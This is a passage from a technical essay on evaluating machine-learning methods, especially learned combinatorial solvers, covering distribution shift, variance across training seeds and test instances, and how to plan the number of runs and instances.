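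*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 reanalysis on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, first examined the scatter in scores between the 50 versions of the test, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had presented as noteworthy. Llama-3-8B scored 74 percent on the original 100 questions and roughly 69 to 81 percent on the new versions. Those scores fall within the Wilson confidence interval for 74 correct answers out of 100, which runs from about 65 to 82 percent. The scatter was smaller than independent questions would produce, probably because all 50 versions share the same 100 templates.

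The ICLR post offers a different explanation for the average decline, suggesting that templates can make the arithmetic harder. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, of which 14 are bouncy balls. The template for it draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it can't reproduce the original question. The post measured how often two models make mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, then used those error rates to estimate each model's chance of getting all three sums in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1 percent with the template's ranges and 86.6 percent with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole decline of 5.9 points on the benchmark. For Llama-3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. One template can't show how much of the benchmark's decline comes from arithmetic,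 but it shows that a rebuilt question can be harder without testing reasoning any better.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined the full set of questions. They reran 20 of the 25 models, fitted a logistic model with a separate difficulty for each template, and resampled whole templates to get intervals. Only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly. Chance alone would produce about one false positive in 20 tests at the 5 percent level, so some of the changes are probably real. But 100 templates are too few to detect small changes, and the other 12 models may also have declined slightly.

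The new questions had larger numbers overall. To measure the effect of this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question. The sum is 5.1 for the toy question, which contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, and 7.6 for a version with 50, 50, 50 and 300. After they allowed for this difference, the change remained significant in only about half of the eight models.

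Anyone who rebuilds a solver benchmark can check for such a mismatch before testing any network by running a conventional solver on the old and new instances. If the solver takes much longer on the new ones, a drop in the networks' solve rates would not be surprising. The methods may still rank in the same order, as the ImageNet classifiers did.

### Changed generator settings

Changing the generator's settings produces a distribution shift. Testing the old checkpoints on the shifted instances shows whether the trained networks can cope with unfamiliar ones, while training new checkpoints under the new settings shows whether the method's advantage depends on the original settings.

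Phua and colleagues retrained their transformers on random 3-SAT with 4.26 clauses per variable, compared with 4.0 before. This is the harder ratio from their 75-variable test. The new formulas still have 50 variables but no hidden solution, and a conventional solver removed the unsatisfiable ones before the test. The table gives solve rates in percent with the history kept, including those of the intermediate mask that shows only recent history:

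| Mask | Hidden solution, ratio 4.0 | Random, ratio 4.26 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 28.9 ± 1.9 | 25.6 ± 1.6 |
| Recent history | 28.2 ± 1.8 | 21.4 ± 2.8 |
| Causal | 16.5 ± 11.2 | 16.0 ± 7.2 |

SSA leads the causal mask by 9.6 points on the random formulas. Assuming five checkpoints per mask, as in the main comparison, a t interval over training runs extends from about 0.7 to 18.5 points. This interval narrowly excludes zero, whereas the interval for the original 12.4-point lead included it. The two leads are also compatible in size, but this is a weak test. The standard error of their difference is about 6 points, so any new lead between roughly 1 and 24 points would also have been compatible with the original.

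The experiment resolves the worry about hidden solutions, because SSA still leads without any hint from the generator, and the causal mask does about as well as before. However, the ratio, the type of formula and the training data all changed together, so it is unclear which of them lowered SSA's score by 3.3 points. The experiment also covers only tests with the history kept, while the much larger lead of 88.6 points came from tests with the history discarded.

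There is no general reason to expect one solver's lead over another to stay the same size when the test settings change. In graph colouring, where a solver has to give neighbouring nodes different colours, one SSA checkpoint solved 69.5 percent of graphs within 2,048 tokens and one causal checkpoint solved 68.5 percent. When Phua and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, SSA rose to 97 percent and the causal checkpoint stayed at 68.5 percent. The lead also grew with graph size. With the larger token limit and several checkpoints per mask, SSA's average lead was 28.4 points on graphs with 30 nodes and 96.0 points on graphs with 50 nodes, because the causal networks solved almost none of the larger graphs.

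### Routing solvers on unfamiliar problems

Routing research offers many tests of old checkpoints under new settings. Luo and colleagues took nine published networks, all trained on delivery problems in which a vehicle can carry 50 units, and changed only that capacity. An average customer needs 5 units. A vehicle with a capacity of 10 can serve about two customers per trip, while one with a capacity of 500 can usually serve all 100 customers in a single trip. The table gives the average optimality gap of five of the networks, in percent:

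| Solver | Capacity 10 | Capacity 50 | Capacity 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BQ | 18.02 | 3.25 | 8.16 |
| POMO | 20.26 | 3.66 | 34.12 |
| LEHD | 36.56 | 4.22 | 6.82 |
| MDAM | 7.47 | 5.38 | 23.91 |
| INViT | 17.44 | 7.85 | 13.71 |

The ranking of the nine networks changes greatly with capacity. When capacity rises from the familiar 50 to 500, POMO falls from second to last and INViT rises from last to third. MDAM is seventh at 50 but first at 10, and LEHD is best at 500 but second worst at 10.

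POMO's network design can still handle both very large and very small vehicles if it gets suitable training. When a vehicle can serve everyone in one trip, the task becomes a travelling salesman problem. Luo and colleagues took a POMO network trained on that problem and ran it at a capacity of 500, where its gap was 2.5 percent, smaller than that of any of the nine. At a capacity of 10, a POMO network trained on routes that need not return to the depot had a gap of 1.9 percent, again the smallest. Luo and colleagues then trained a new network on the whole range of capacities. It beat the best existing network at five of the seven capacities they tested but was slightly worse at 50 and 100.

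Changing the problem size can have an even stronger effect. Liu and colleagues trained DACT, which improves a finished tour step by step, on maps with 50 randomly placed stops. On average, its tours were within 0.02 percent of optimal on other maps of that size but 27.5 percent longer than optimal on maps with 100 stops. DACT can learn the larger problem, since a network trained on 100 stops produced tours only 0.66 percent longer than optimal on maps of that size. POMO transferred much better. Its tours on 100-stop maps were 0.67 percent longer than optimal after training on 50 stops and 0.13 percent longer after training on 100.

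Sometimes a network fails because of how a program presents the instance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems*, ran a LEHD network trained on 100-stop tours on maps up to a thousand times larger. At each step the network saw only the 100 nearest unvisited stops. These form small patches of various shapes, unlike the evenly spread maps it had trained on. Chen and colleagues then tried transforming each patch to look more like a training map before the network saw it. The table compares the two versions with random insertion, a simple rule that adds stops in random order wherever they lengthen the tour least. All gaps are in percent:

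| Stops | LEHD, patches unchanged | LEHD, patches transformed | Random insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.45 | 2.96 | 12.9 |
| 5,000 | 12.80 | 3.32 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 17.42 | 3.77 | 13.9 |
| 50,000 | 48.00 | 3.42 | 14.2 |
| 100,000 | 121.42 | 3.24 | 14.2 |

Without the transformation, the network's lead over random insertion nearly disappears at 5,000 stops and reverses at 10,000. With it, the same weights produce a gap that hardly depends on size. A failure under changed settings can therefore mean that the network learned a narrow rule, that it never trained on the right kind of instance, or that the surrounding program gives it unfamiliar input. If the lead holds, it doesn't depend on the particular value of the changed setting, but it may still depend on other settings.

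### Another generator or a benchmark library

The broadest of these checks tests the solvers on instances from a different source. If one solver keeps its lead, that lead does not depend on a quirk of the first generator, even one that nobody has noticed. A lost lead is hard to trace to one cause, because instances from another source usually differ in size, structure and difficulty at the same time.

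Changing only the layout of the stops can affect a solver's performance. Liu and colleagues used one generator that scatters stops evenly over a map and another that puts them in clusters. On maps with 100 evenly scattered stops, POMO had a gap of 0.13 percent after training on such maps, 0.92 percent after training on clustered ones, and 0.24 percent after training on a mixture.

They also compared two ways of improving LKH, a conventional solver for the travelling salesman problem. One uses an automatic tool to tune LKH's settings on a set of training maps. The other, NeuroLKH, trains a network to suggest which connections LKH should consider. On clustered maps with 1,000 stops, after tuning or training on maps of the same kind, the tuned LKH did better, with an average gap about one-fortieth of NeuroLKH's. On evenly scattered maps, NeuroLKH did better, with about a quarter of the tuned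 LKH's gap.

Neither result predicted what would happen on 30 instances from three public libraries, which include maps of countries and layouts of computer chips with between 1,000 and 10,000 points. Liu and colleagues ran every solver ten times on each instance and counted how often it found the best known tour. These are the totals out of 300 runs:

| Training maps | Tuned LKH | NeuroLKH |
|---|---|---|
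| Evenly scattered | 121 | 99 |
| Clustered | 111 | 145 |
| Half of each | 75 | 153 |

LKH succeeded 117 times with its default settings, so tuning it on the mixture made it considerably worse on the libraries. EAX, a conventional solver with no training, succeeded 233 times.

Among the solvers trained on clustered maps, NeuroLKH now leads the tuned solver by 34 successes on the libraries, an apparent reversal, but this doesn't establish that NeuroLKH is better. The ten runs on one instance are repeated measurements, so there are only 30 units to compare. With the instance as the unit, the lead is 11 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −10 to 32. The tuned solver's huge advantage on clustered maps clearly did not carry over. After training on the mixture, NeuroLKH leads by 26 points, with an interval from about 10 to 42, which excludes zero. Liu and colleagues write that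 NeuroLKH consistently did better than the tuned solver with the same training maps, but the totals for evenly scattered maps don't support this.

Both intervals apply to finished solvers, so they don't cover another training run of NeuroLKH. They also assume that the 30 instances are a sample, though Liu and colleagues selected them from existing collections.

### Equal checkpoints can separate

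Testing a single checkpoint per method is riskier under a distribution shift than on familiar instances. Jordan found that image classifiers with nearly equal true accuracy on familiar photographs differed much more on sketches. The ranking of the nine delivery networks could therefore depend partly on which training run each research group released.

A test by Phua and colleagues shows the same effect in a learned solver. Their three causal transformers trained on 100,000 single search states solved 93.0 ± 2.0 percent of the formulas when the network chose the next variable. When the program picked the variable at random instead, the search led the networks into states they would otherwise have avoided, and the solve rate on the same formulas fell to 86.0 ± 6.9 percent. The choice of formulas and the random picks could explain a standard deviation of at most about 2.5 points, and equally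 good checkpoints would show a spread of 6.9 points less than once in a thousand experiments. The three networks had therefore learned rules of different quality, although this difference was not visible in their original scores.

The five SSA checkpoints scored similarly on the test with random variables, at 89.5 ± 1.1 percent. SSA led the causal transformers by 3.5 points on this test, but with only three causal checkpoints, the true difference could easily be zero. On the original test, SSA and the causal transformers were almost tied, at 93.4 and 93.0 percent.

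### When a lead replicates but its explanation fails

Testing on new instances can confirm that one network outperforms another, but it can't identify the reason. If the networks differ in several ways, those differences are the same on every test set, so finding the cause takes an experiment that varies one of them at a time.

Phua and colleagues tested their claim that the causal mask makes a network's choices depend on past steps. They collected 28,420 pairs of searches that had reached the same state by different routes and gave the networks both histories. The path alone changed the causal networks' preferred next action in 29 percent of pairs. SSA's choice never changed, as its design guarantees. This test supports the explanation more directly than another set of formulas could.

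Reveron-Fonseca tested a similar explanation, and most of it failed. In his grid world, an agent must find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps but sees only the small area in front of it. An LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from step to step, led a small memory-free network by 25.1 points over 30 training seeds, with an interval from 20.8 to 29.5. The natural explanation is that the LSTM remembers what it has seen.

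For the follow-up, Reveron-Fonseca set aside 64 new maps. He used separate validation maps to choose a checkpoint from each run, and committed to the main analysis before opening the new set. On the new maps, the LSTM again led the same small network, by 34.1 points over ten new training seeds, with an interval from 31.6 to 38.2. The lead was significantly larger than before, perhaps because the agents had trained for longer and because he now chose the best checkpoint instead of using the last.

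But the LSTM had another advantage, which was that it could count steps. The reward for picking up the ball falls steadily with time, and each attempt ends after 32 steps, so knowing the time is useful even to an agent that remembers nothing about the map. Reveron-Fonseca therefore gave some memory-free agents the current step number as an extra input. He also tested an LSTM whose internal state he erased before every step. The table gives success rates on the sealed maps:

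| Agent | Without the step number | With the step number |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% | not tested |
| LSTM, state erased | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Memory-free, same size as the LSTM | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| Memory-free, small | 61.9% | 90.7% |

Before training these agents, Reveron-Fonseca decided that the memory explanation required a lead of at least 15 points over a memory-free network of the same size that was given the time. The lead was 3.3 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.0. Memory may account for some of that lead, but not for most of the original 25 or 34 points.

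The LSTM needs its internal state, since erasing it lowers the score by 28 points. However, giving the erased version the step number restores about 24 of them. Reveron-Fonseca added that test after seeing the main result, so it is exploratory, but the improvement appeared on all ten training seeds. He could also recover the step number fairly accurately from the trained LSTM's internal state using a linear formula.

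He suggests this happens because training compares the reward an agent gets with the reward it predicted. An agent that can't tell the time has to predict the same reward from the same view early and late in an attempt, which makes the training signal less accurate. He did not test this explanation with a reward that stays constant over time.

Testing on more maps could not have exposed the mistaken explanation, because the LSTM can count steps on any map. Comparing the LSTM with a memory-free agent that had a clock did expose it, but did not establish whether the last 3 points come from remembering the map or from tracking time more accurately.

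## How many training runs and how many test instances a claim needs

A researcher with limited compute has to divide it between training runs and test instances. The best split depends on how much compute each takes and how much each contributes to the error. For conventional solvers that make random choices, a known rule for a similar problem is to favour instances. Learned solvers need a different rule because training a network takes a lot of compute, but the trained network can then attempt any number of instances.

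### One run on each of many instances

Stochastic heuristics are hand-written search programs that make random choices as they run. In 2004 Birattari asked how to use a fixed number of runs to estimate such a program's average performance over a problem class. Chiarandini gives the answer in the lecture slides *Race*, which is to use a different problem instance for each run.

The proof is short. If the program runs K times on each of N instances, there are R = NK runs in total, and

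Var(average) = V_instance/N + V_noise/(NK) = V_instance/N + V_noise/R

With R fixed, K does not affect the noise term, and the instance term is smallest when N = R, that is, when K = 1.

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown relied on this result in *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs* when they compared 1,000 configurations of each of three solvers for satisfiability and integer programming. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) uses the same proof to justify running a coding agent once on each rewritten version of a program. The rule's drawback is that a single run reveals very little about how a randomized program behaves on a particular instance.

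The proof assumes that every run makes fresh random choices. In a learned solver, many of those choices happen during training, and the resulting checkpoint then attempts every instance. Following the rule literally would mean training a new network for each instance. For the invented method that solves 20 percent of instances, 200 networks with one instance each would give a standard error of √(0.16/200), or 2.8 points. Five networks that all attempt the same 200 instances give 3.0 points, so the other 195 training runs would reduce the standard error by only about 0.2 points.

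Birattari's rule still applies to a trained solver that samples its answers. If the generator can supply more instances, one attempt on each of 600 instances gives a better estimate of the average than three attempts on each of 200.

### Dividing a budget between training and testing

Suppose we train each of two methods S times and test every resulting checkpoint on the same N instances. Let C be the compute needed to train one checkpoint and c the compute needed to test it on one instance. Each method then needs S(C + cN) compute in total.

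If the claim covers only a fixed test set, the instance effects don't count as error. The variance of the gap between the methods is V_model/S + V_interaction/(SN), where both components describe the differences between paired runs. (For unpaired runs, they are the sums of the two methods' components.) Multiplying the variance by the cost removes S:

(V_model + V_interaction/N)(C + cN) = V_model·C + V_interaction·c + V_model·cN + V_interaction·C/N

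Only the last two terms depend on N. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

N = √[ (C/c) × (V_interaction/V_model) ]

Suppose that training a network takes as much computing as testing it on 10,000 instances, and that V_interaction is 40 times V_model, as in the invented example. The best number of instances per checkpoint is then √400,000, or about 630, and testing takes 6 percent of the computing. The budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a researcher with more computing should train more networks and keep the number of instances per checkpoint the same.

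The exact number matters little, as the extra cost of reaching the same precision with other values of N shows:

| Instances per checkpoint | Extra computing |
|---|---|
| 630 | none |
| 200 or 2,000 | 8% |
| 100 or 4,000 | 25% |
| 50 or 8,000 | 60% |

Misjudging either ratio by a factor of ten changes N by a factor of about three, which adds only 8 percent to the cost.

The best N can differ greatly between systems. For the causal 3-SAT checkpoints with the history kept, V_interaction is at most about 11 times V_model. If a training run again took 10,000 times as much compute as testing on one formula, the best N would be at most about 330, so the 200 formulas that Phua and colleagues used were nearly ideal. For Jordan's 64-epoch image classifiers, V_interaction is roughly 190,000 times V_model. Each of those networks trained on 50,000 images 64 times over, so if a training image takes three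 times as much compute as a test image, the best N is more than a million. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so it makes sense to use them all.

A claim about the whole problem class needs more instances, because instances that suit one method better than the other add a term D/N to the variance. D is the variance across instances of the difference between the two methods' chances of success. If B is the computing available per method, the best N is

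N = √[ (C/c) × (V_interaction + D × B/C) / V_model ]

If D is 10 times V_model and the budget would cover ten training runs per method, the answer in the example rises from 630 to about 1,180.

### The smallest difference worth detecting

The formula for N divides up a budget but doesn't show whether the budget is large enough. That depends on the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect and on the power of the test, which is the probability of detecting such a difference if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80 percent power with a 5 percent significance threshold. If scores have standard deviation σ across training runs and the true difference is Δ, the usual approximation for two unpaired groups is

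runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

For runs paired by seed, the number needed is 7.85 × σ_d²/Δ², where σ_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences and Δ is the difference to detect. Halving Δ quadruples the number of runs needed, whether or not the runs are paired.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies the unpaired formula to its own measurements and finds that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, while detecting a 2-point gain takes about 100. Both figures imply a σ of about 5 points. σ has to be estimated from independent training runs, as the guide warns.

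A claim that two methods perform equally well also needs a sample-size calculation. A non-significant difference doesn't establish equality, especially after two or three runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) uses a test in which the researcher chooses a margin beforehand and counts the methods as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within it. If the methods are truly equal, 80 percent power requires about 17.1 × σ²/margin² runs per method.

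Knopov and Shvai applied this to a comparison of two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. On a score from 0 to 1, the averages differed by less than 0.006, which is within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the test could not establish equivalence. In simulations matched to the data, tests with two runs per method established equivalence only about 3 percent of the time, even when the methods were identical. According to the formula, the comparison needed twelve runs per method.

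### Choosing the number of instances

*Sample size estimation for power and accuracy* (Campelo and Takahashi, 2018) calculates the number of instances and the number of repeated runs separately for conventional heuristics. The number of instances sets the power of the comparison over the problem class. The researcher first chooses the smallest relevant effect, d, which is the smallest average difference worth detecting divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences across instances. A paired t-test with 80 percent power then needs about 34 instances for d = 0.5 and about 128 for d = 0.25.

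More repeated runs give a more precise estimate of the difference between the two algorithms on each instance. The program runs both algorithms several times, then adds runs until the standard error of that difference falls below a chosen limit. The total number of runs is smallest when each algorithm's share is proportional to its standard deviation, so the more variable algorithm runs more often.

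The method also works for several algorithms if the experiment is treated as a set of paired tests with a stricter threshold. Comparing a new solver with five others at d = 0.5 takes about 50 instances if each test uses a 1 percent threshold. Holm's correction, which relaxes the threshold after each significant result, can reduce that number somewhat.

Choosing a smallest relevant effect also protects against using too many instances. With enough instances, any difference becomes statistically significant, even one caused by an implementation detail. Campelo and Takahashi argue for this reason against simply using as many instances as the computer can handle.

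For learned solvers, this calculation applies to comparing two finished checkpoints, not two training methods. In the earlier example, one checkpoint solved 30 percent of instances and the other 36 percent, and the paired differences had a variance of 0.156. With that variance, detecting a true 6-point gap with 80 percent power takes about 340 instances, but the example had 200.

Many researchers choose the number of repeated runs by convention. *Learning to Assess the Reliability of Number-of-Runs Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (Gjorgjieva, Tuba and Eftimov, 2026) lists 15, 25, 30 and 50 as typical choices. An earlier method that stops once the results look stable saved about half the runs, but some of its estimates were off by 5 to 25 percent. Gjorgjieva and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the bad estimates, but got acceptable classifiers for only 64 of 132 combinations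 of optimizer and stopping rule.

### Thirty seeds for each of two agents

Reveron-Fonseca measured all the components needed for such a plan in the first part of his grid-world study, which compared the LSTM with the small memory-free network on 64 maps. He trained both agents with the same 30 seeds. The 60 runs took about six and a half hours on a laptop.

The memory-free network succeeded 59 percent of the time. The table gives its variance components, and what each contributes to the squared standard error with 30 seeds, 64 maps and one attempt per map:

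| Source | Component | Contribution, in squared points |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 1.1 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 14.2 |
| Seed and map together | 0.0184 | 0.1 |
| Inference noise | 0.1313 | 0.7 |

If the claim covers new maps, the choice of maps is the largest source of uncertainty. Even with unlimited training seeds, testing on 64 maps would leave a 95 percent margin of 7.4 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take at least 140 maps. If the claim covers only these 64 maps, the choice of maps adds no uncertainty and the training seed is the largest source.

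Reveron-Fonseca calculated how many paired seeds would be needed to detect a given gap between the agents with 80 percent power. He did this for three measures: success at the end of training, the average height of the learning curve, and whether the agent had "acquired" the task. An agent had acquired the task if its success on validation maps reached a threshold, usually 75 percent, at two checks in a row.

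| Measure | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 3 seeds | 11 | 43 |
| Learning curve | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Task acquired | 24 | 93 | 369 |

The verdict needs so many seeds because about 76 percent of its variation between runs is inference noise. Replaying the same networks changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM networks. With three replays per network, detecting a 10-point gap in the verdict takes 46 seeds instead of 93. Replays help less with final success, where most of the variation comes from differences between networks. Three replays per network reduce the seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap there from 43 to 36.

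By the same formula, detecting the gap between the agents would take two seeds for final success, where they differed by 25.1 points, and six or seven for the learning curve, where they differed by only 5.8. The learning curve seems to need the fewest seeds only if its points are treated as comparable with points of final success, which they are not.

The smallest numbers in the table are too low because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. The figures for final success imply that the paired gap has a standard deviation of about 11.6 points across seeds. With three seeds, a t-test would detect a true 20-point gap only about 38 percent of the time, and reaching 80 percent takes five seeds. For a 10-point gap, using the t-test raises the number of seeds needed from 11 to about 13. Pairing by seed reduced this variation very little, since the gap between unrelated runs of the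 two agents would have a standard deviation of about 12 points.

Estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only the 64 test maps, and 178 if it covers new maps. In the second case, the choice of maps alone accounts for nearly 90 percent of the variance that a 5-point margin allows. Doubling the maps to 128 would reduce the number of seeds needed from 178 to a little over 30.

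His running times also give a rough ratio of training time to time per attempt. Training the small network took 4.7 minutes, and one minute was enough to replay about 2,200 attempts, so a training run took as long as roughly 10,000 attempts. Interaction and inference noise together were 47 times the seed component. With noise added to the interaction, the allocation formula then gives about 700 maps per network for a fixed-set comparison. Using 64 maps takes about 50 percent more computing to reach the same precision.

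### From a pilot to a plan

A small pilot experiment can supply the numbers for planning a larger one:

1. Write down the claim, including whether it covers new training runs and new instances, and the smallest difference worth detecting.
2. Train about five networks per method, test them all on the same few hundred instances, and keep every outcome.
3. Estimate the variance components from the table of outcomes, and divide each by the number of runs or instances planned.
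4. Spend the remaining computing on whatever reduces the largest terms most cheaply. Train more networks if the model term dominates, add instances if the instance term does, and make more attempts if inference noise does and new instances are unavailable.
5. Fix the final numbers before the main experiment, and leave the pilot runs out of its analysis.

Leaving the pilot runs out of the final test keeps the analysis simple. If they are included, the number of runs in the test depends partly on the data being analysed, and the ordinary false-positive rate may no longer hold.

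For the 3-SAT transformers with the history kept, results vary much more between training runs than they do because of the choice of test instances. If SSA's true lead equals the observed 12.4 points, and the two methods' standard deviations across runs are 11.2 and 1.9 points, a comparison needs about nine runs per method for 80 percent power. Planning for the observed lead is risky because the true lead may be smaller, and detecting a 5-point lead would take more than 40 runs per method.

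The two methods don't need equal numbers of runs. Campelo and Takahashi's rule for dividing repeated runs also works for training runs that take equal compute. With ten runs split evenly between the masks, the standard error of the gap is 5.1 points, while eight causal runs and two SSA runs would give 4.2. However, two runs are too few to check whether SSA is that consistent.

Data from training logs can sometimes substitute for extra runs. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) adjusted final scores using measurements from early in training. In the best case, this made 50 runs as informative as 76. With fewer than 15 runs, estimating the adjustment added more error than the adjustment removed, so the method does not help a study limited to five runs.

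### How far to trust a small pilot

A variance estimated from a few runs is very imprecise, and the required number of runs is proportional to it. If scores follow a bell curve and both methods have the same variance, the 95 percent range for the true variance is as follows:

| Pilot runs per method | True variance, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 to 40 |
| 5 | 0.46 to 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.57 to 2.2 |
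| 30 | 0.72 to 1.5 |

In Knopov and Shvai's example with two runs per method, the recommendation of twelve runs could therefore have been anywhere from 4 to about 430. The plan of nine runs per method for the 3-SAT transformers is almost as uncertain. Nearly all of its variance comes from five causal runs, so the recommended number could be anywhere from 5 to more than 50.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech-recognition models, based its seed requirements on six runs and describes them as accurate "only to an order of magnitude". One requirement in its table is 94 seeds, which the paper interprets as more than anyone will train.

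Small pilots underestimate the variance more often than they overestimate it, so an experiment planned from one is more likely to have too few runs than too many. Knopov and Shvai showed this using a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their training seed. An experiment needed 33 runs per group to have 80 percent power to show that two groups of these networks were equivalent to within one percentage point. Knopov and Shvai repeatedly drew pilots of five runs per group and used each to plan a new experiment. Two-thirds of the pilots recommended too few runs, with a median of 24, and the resulting experiments succeeded only 60 percent of the time.

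A few seeds made this worse by producing much weaker networks. A pilot of ten runs in total had a 60 percent chance of including none of the worst 5 percent of runs.

The remedy tested was to plan with an upper confidence bound on the variance instead of the estimate itself. For five runs per method, an 80 percent bound is about 1.74 times the estimate. Using this bound raised the median recommendation to 39 runs and the success rate to 78 percent. For a pilot of five paired differences, the multiplier is about 2.4, because the variance is estimated from fewer independent deviations.

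Errors in the variance estimates matter less for the allocation formula than for the power formula, because the allocation formula uses the square root of a ratio and the quantity it minimizes changes little near the minimum. Even with 30 seeds, Reveron-Fonseca's interval for the small network's seed component runs from 0.0012 to 0.0053. Over that range, the recommended number of maps varies only from about 540 to 1,140. A small pilot can therefore show whether to test on 60 instances or 600, but it can't reliably show whether ten training runs are enough or thirty are needed.

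### When only one training run is affordable

If a network costs too much to train twice, a single checkpoint can still support a claim about its own performance on the problem class. The paper should report the number of test instances, the solve rate with its sampling error, and a paired interval for the difference from any rival checkpoint, and should state that each method had one training run. *OSCC* (2026), a study of learning in games with hidden information, recommends naming both the training seed and the unit of evaluation.

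It is still unclear whether the training method is better. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, intervals computed by resampling only the test items contained the true difference between methods as little as 53 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95 percent.

A reader can still work out how much variation between seeds would explain a lead. If both methods have a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. A lead is therefore larger than chance would normally produce only if it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, the threshold that *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* uses. A 6-point lead passes this test only if σ is below about 2.2 points. An author with one run can report this limit on σ beside the lead, so anyone who later measures σ can check the result.

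If Phua and colleagues had trained only one network per mask on 3-SAT, the strength of their evidence would have depended on whether the history was kept. With the history discarded, two single runs would have to differ by about 5 points. The lead was 88.6 points, so one run of each would have convinced anyone who knew how much scores vary between runs. With the history kept, the runs would have to differ by about 22 points, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the causal network would have come out ahead about one time in seven.

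An author who can't measure σ may borrow it from a smaller model or an earlier paper, but σ can change a great deal with the training conditions. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, the number of seeds needed to detect the same difference fell from five to one when the training data grew from 460 to 960 hours of speech. Releasing the training code and the outcome on every instance is more useful than a borrowed σ, because it lets another group train a second network and add a row to the table.
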